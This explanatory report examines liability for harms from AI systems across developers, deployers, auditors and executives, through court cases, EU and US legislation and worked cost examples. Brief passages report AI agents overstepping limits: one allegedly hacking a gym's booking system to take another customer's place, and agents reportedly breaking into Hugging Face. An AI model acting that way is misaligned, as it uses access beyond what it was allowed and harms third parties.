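An auditor can do careful work and still miss a fault that later harms someone. The hiring program could pass its audit and then, at a branch with different applicants, turn away women who would have done the job well. A rejected applicant who found out might want to sue, but it isn't obvious whom. The AI company trained the language model, the developer built the program around it, the retailer chose the cutoff, and the auditor passed the result.

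### Why blame scatters

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for the outcome. In the hiring example, each party could have a true excuse: the AI company never promised that its model could judge CVs, the developer had tested a different cutoff, the retailer couldn't see how the scores worked, and the auditor had reported only on a sample.

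Contracts spread responsibility further, because each company tries to pass the risk on. JPMorgan, for example, makes the customer bear losses caused by an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Open models also make it harder to assign blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud. If the agent harms another company, the victim could plausibly blame the model's maker, the cloud provider or the business.

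Blame can also fall on whoever was nearest the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

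Vasquez deserved some of the blame, since her job was to watch the road. But she had no say over the software or the brakes, and the investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly. A recruiter is in the same position when she rejects 300 low-scoring applicants in an afternoon because the retailer left her no time to read their CVs.

### Why an audit should not move the responsibility

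In financial auditing, management has long been responsible for the company's accounts, and the auditor only for its opinion of them. The same division makes sense for AI, because the developer and deployer decide whether to release or use a system, can change or stop it, and profit from it. If passing an audit moved responsibility to the auditor, they would have less reason to fix problems the auditor missed.

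Companies have tried to deny responsibility for their AI systems. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada after a grandmother's death in 2022, and the airline's chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded about C$650 in damages. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would be hard to argue against in a larger case.

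An executive who relies on a supplier's word can still be held responsible when a system fails. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. A regulator later fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the supplier was ready. He had received assurances from the supplier but had not tested them properly.

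The deployer should answer to the injured person even if it rented a model it can't inspect, because it chose to use the model and can demand a contract that makes the developer reimburse it. The injured person had no part in that choice and shouldn't have to work out which company's component failed. A responsibility matrix drawn up before launch would help the companies settle responsibility between themselves.

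### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Axios describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another customer's place. The developer, the company that deployed the agent and the user could all share the blame. Who is held liable depends largely on which liability rule a court applies.

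| Rule | What the injured person must show | When a developer pays | When a deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | It tested, released or monitored the system carelessly | It chose, configured or supervised the system carelessly |
| Strict liability | The system or activity caused the harm | The law makes it answer for the activity, however careful it was | The same |
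| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | It made the defective product or component | It sold the product as its own or changed it substantially |

To prove negligence, the gym's lawyers would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested for hacking or blocked it. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Industry practice matters, but it doesn't settle the case. In 1932 Hand ruled against the owners of two tugboats that had sailed into a storm without working radios, even though few tugs carried radios for weather reports at the time. He reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. An AI company could therefore lose even if an audit showed that it had followed common practice.

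Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges think AI is socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness while the industry is still working out what reasonable care looks like. Good audits could help by recording what competent developers do.

Victims don't always need access to the model to prove their case. Anat Lior of Drexel University gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can reasonably infer fault from the incident alone. This wouldn't work for the hiring program, because a single rejection looks the same whether it was fair or not.

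Courts can also divide damages among those at fault. In August 2025 a Miami jury decided a case about a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked down for his phone. The jury set the victims' compensation at $129 million and found Tesla 33% at fault, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Under joint and several liability, which Florida has mostly abolished, the victims could have claimed the whole $129 million from Tesla, which would then have had to recover the driver's share from him. The rule protects victims when one defendant can't pay, but it can make a rich company pay for other people's mistakes.

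Product liability falls between the other two rules. The injured person has to show a defect but often doesn't have to show carelessness. In American design-defect cases, however, victims often have to show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to proving negligence. It was also unclear for years whether software counted as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, cited in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had talked at length with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed.

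### What Europe's new rules cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was at fault. ActuIA points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable even if another company built it. A business that substantially modifies a product can also count as its manufacturer. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can't use a contract to avoid paying the victim.

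The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose evidence. The court can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules. It can sometimes also presume a defect or a causal link where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Passing an audit is not a defence in itself, but it could help a company show that it had followed the rules.

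However, the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't count, so neither the rejected job applicant nor a customer whose agent made a bad trade could claim. Only people can claim, so the gym couldn't either. The directive also applies only to products that a company has put on the market, which probably excludes a model that breaks into another company's computers during internal tests.

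A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault, then withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. The Parliament debated the matter in October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that covers testing and development, and compared AI to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

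Kokalari's reply misses part of the complaint. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but a fine doesn't compensate the person who was hurt.

### Proposals in Congress

The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. In the fitness case, the gym and the customer who lost a place are third parties, and the user presumably didn't intend a hack, so the developer would probably have to pay. The draft seems less likely to help a user harmed by a chatbot, because a user isn't a third party. The outline published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also includes civil penalties, but those would normally go to the government.

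Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Sam Altman floated a similar idea after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. His idea would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so evidently not all companies oppose liability.

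The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary argues that society otherwise bears the consequences of companies' decisions. According to the National Law Review, deployers who modified or misused a system could be liable, while other deployers could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. A retailer buying a hiring program would therefore have good reason to check the vendor's finances. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another Senate bill that would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable where both contributed to the harm, and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

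Audits and lawsuits can coexist. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would require outside audits of frontier developers but preserve existing remedies under state common law, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). In September, senators negotiated a draft that includes a duty of care, the legal basis for negligence claims, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither proposal is law, and legislators often trade away liability first. California's SB 53 lost its liability provisions after industry lobbying, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

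### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on hiring software is a 2023 lawsuit against the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes.

American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday was such an agent, because its software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying employers' criteria. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those that the software had a discriminatory effect. In May 2025 she let other applicants over forty nationwide join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the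 period, so the group may be the largest of its kind.

On 6 March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from such effects, HR Dive (2026) reports. She dismissed one applicant's disability claim because he had not explained how the software disadvantaged him, but let him revise it. The revised complaint alleged that the software uses gaps in employment and patterns of medical leave, which often go with conditions such as cancer. In June she refused to dismiss the revised claims, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She also let claims under California law proceed, which could make a vendor based there liable for discrimination across the country. The American Society of Employers' *Update on the Mobley AI Applicant Class Action Case Against Workday* says this ruling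 may stretch the law and an appeals court could overturn it.

No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The company denies it and says that its tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. But software can disadvantage people who have been sick, without identifying them, if it lowers applicants' scores for a year away from work. An audit done only to satisfy New York City's law would not have tested for this.

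The ruling on agents is puzzling because an agent normally acts under someone's control, and employers can't see how Workday's software scores people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that employers keep enough control if they can audit the results, override a decision, switch off a feature or end the contract. He would not count vendors as agents if they only supply a tool, such as a database without scores. This distinction is sensible and fits the hiring example, where the developer's scores largely determine who gets an interview. The retailer would also be liable, since the law covers the employer directly.

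### A $2 million precaution

Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm by $3 million, from $5 million to $2 million.

Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. The table assumes strict liability.

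| Developer's position | Expected payout without the safeguard | Expected payout with it | Saving | Does it spend $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million | Yes |
| An audit certificate cuts its liability to a third | $1.67 million | $0.67 million | $1 million | No |
| It has only $50 million to lose | $2.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | No |

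The developer buys the safeguard only if it expects to pay more than two thirds of the damage. The figures in the last row would also hold if the company were rich but only half of the victims sued, which is a real possibility when rejected applicants don't know that a program scored them. A company might buy the safeguard anyway to protect its reputation or because its engineers insist, but the law would not give it enough reason to.

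The calculation is different under a negligence rule, because a careful company owes nothing even if the accident happens. A developer with $50 million to lose would buy the safeguard, because that would save its whole expected payout of $2.5 million. With the certificate, the safeguard would save it only $1.67 million, so it still wouldn't buy it. This assumes that a court would notice the missing safeguard, but victims may never learn that the company considered one.

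### Liability shields

An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified AI a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The law as enacted only lets courts treat an audit as evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls such immunity a "carrot", offered in exchange for steps like outside audits and disclosure.

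There are serious arguments for giving audited companies legal immunity. Few companies will volunteer for a demanding audit without a reward, and the promise of immunity could make them more open with the auditor. Private standards can also change faster than case law, which develops through years of lawsuits. After an accident, judges and juries may be too quick to conclude that the company was careless. A small developer might prefer a clear list of requirements to the risk of a ruinous lawsuit.

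The example supports them only if the auditor checks for the safeguard and refuses a certificate without it. A fully liable developer with the safeguard expects to spend $4 million, half on the safeguard and half on damages. If the certificate cuts its liability to a third, its expected spending falls to $2.67 million, so it would pay up to $1.33 million for the audit. With complete immunity, even the developer with $50 million to lose could decide to install the safeguard, as long as the audit cost less than $500,000. The victims' uncompensated losses would then average $2 million instead of $2.5 million because there would be fewer accidents, although anyone who was hurt would get nothing.

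Shielding audited companies from liability weakens their incentive to take precautions that auditors don't check. There are probably many such precautions, because auditors of frontier models still miss a lot and have few settled standards. Companies also learn about new dangers between audits, when full liability would push them to act at once. For now, complete immunity seems too large a reward for being audited. Courts could instead presume that an audited company took reasonable care in the areas the auditor examined, while letting victims prove otherwise. The company should lose even that presumption if it hid anything from the auditor.

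VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a federal bill that would shield AI developers from liability on the basis of disclosure instead of an audit. The bill covered AI used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, who would have remained responsible to their patients and clients. There is some logic to this, since a doctor can ignore the software. But a busy doctor can't test a model, and the bill could have left doctors to take the blame for the software's failures.

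A research safe harbour protects the tester but not the developer. Brundage and colleagues want one for auditors too, if they follow best practice, but warn against creating a "liability gap" in which nobody has to pay.

### Making the auditor pay

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had certified PIP's quality system under the EU's medical device rules. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. After PIP collapsed in 2010, many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

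In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that an outside inspector like TÜV Rheinland has no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but must act on evidence that something is wrong. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's top civil court rejected one patient's claim that year. In 2021 an appeals court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. The EU will use the same kind of inspector for some high-risk AI, so victims' rights may again depend on where they live.

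An auditor that can never be sued has less reason to look closely, but unlimited liability would also be a mistake. Suppose a developer has bought the $2 million safeguard, and its auditor must pay the full $100 million if the accident happens anyway. With a 2% chance of an accident, the auditor's expected liability is $2 million, twice the starting price of an AAL-2 audit. It would have to raise its fee enormously or stop auditing AI. It seems fairer to make auditors pay for careless work up to a limit well above their fee, and to remove the limit if they knowingly mislead people. If no victim can afford to sue a careless auditor, a supervisor could still withdraw its accreditation.

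### Executives who sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in the United States after the Enron scandal, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. They must also confirm that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness in the company's controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

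The chief executive of an AI company could similarly sign a statement before each release. It might name the version the company tested and confirm that staff followed the safety framework and that the auditor received every failed test. This would not prove that the model was safe, but it would make it much harder for the executive to claim later that nobody had mentioned the failures. The signature would mean little if the executive had no power to stop the release. The EU's code of practice already requires companies to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks severe risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The code also requires companies to give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

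Executives who certify false accounts can still be acquitted. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the new certification rule. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's fraud, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Executives have also learned to make their subordinates sign internal certificates first, which can reveal problems but can also give the executives a list of junior people to blame.

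### Insurance and whistleblowers

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of a developer with too few assets for liability to deter it. If the law requires the developer to buy $100 million of cover, a fair premium would be about $5 million without the safeguard and $2 million with it. The developer saves $3 million in premiums by spending $2 million on the safeguard, and anyone it injures gets paid. This is better than the shield on both counts, but it works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists, which an auditor would need to check. Brundage and colleagues propose a smaller step, in which governments would buy frontier AI only from developers with insurance that explicitly covers AI.

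Nuclear power shows how to insure larger accidents. Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the owner of every reactor must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, that makes about $16 billion available. Six frontier developers contributing $166 million each would raise only about $1 billion, so each would have to pay far more to match the nuclear fund. The nuclear law also partly shields the industry, because it caps the industry's liability at the size of the fund.

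No insurance fund could pay for the worst disasters people fear from AI, and no court could collect the damages afterwards. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a contributor to *Frontier AI Auditing*, has proposed awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for some of the larger risk while it still had the money. Courts would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, which would be very difficult.

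Most of these rules depend on somebody finding out what the company knew. Testimony from an engineer who saw a manager turn down the $2 million safeguard could decide a negligence case. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report fraud, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. But the law mainly protects employees of listed companies and their contractors who report fraud or breaches of financial rules. An engineer at a private AI company who reports a skipped safety test may have to rely on state laws such as California's. The Great American AI Act, which is still a draft, would add federal protection for whistleblowers, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026).
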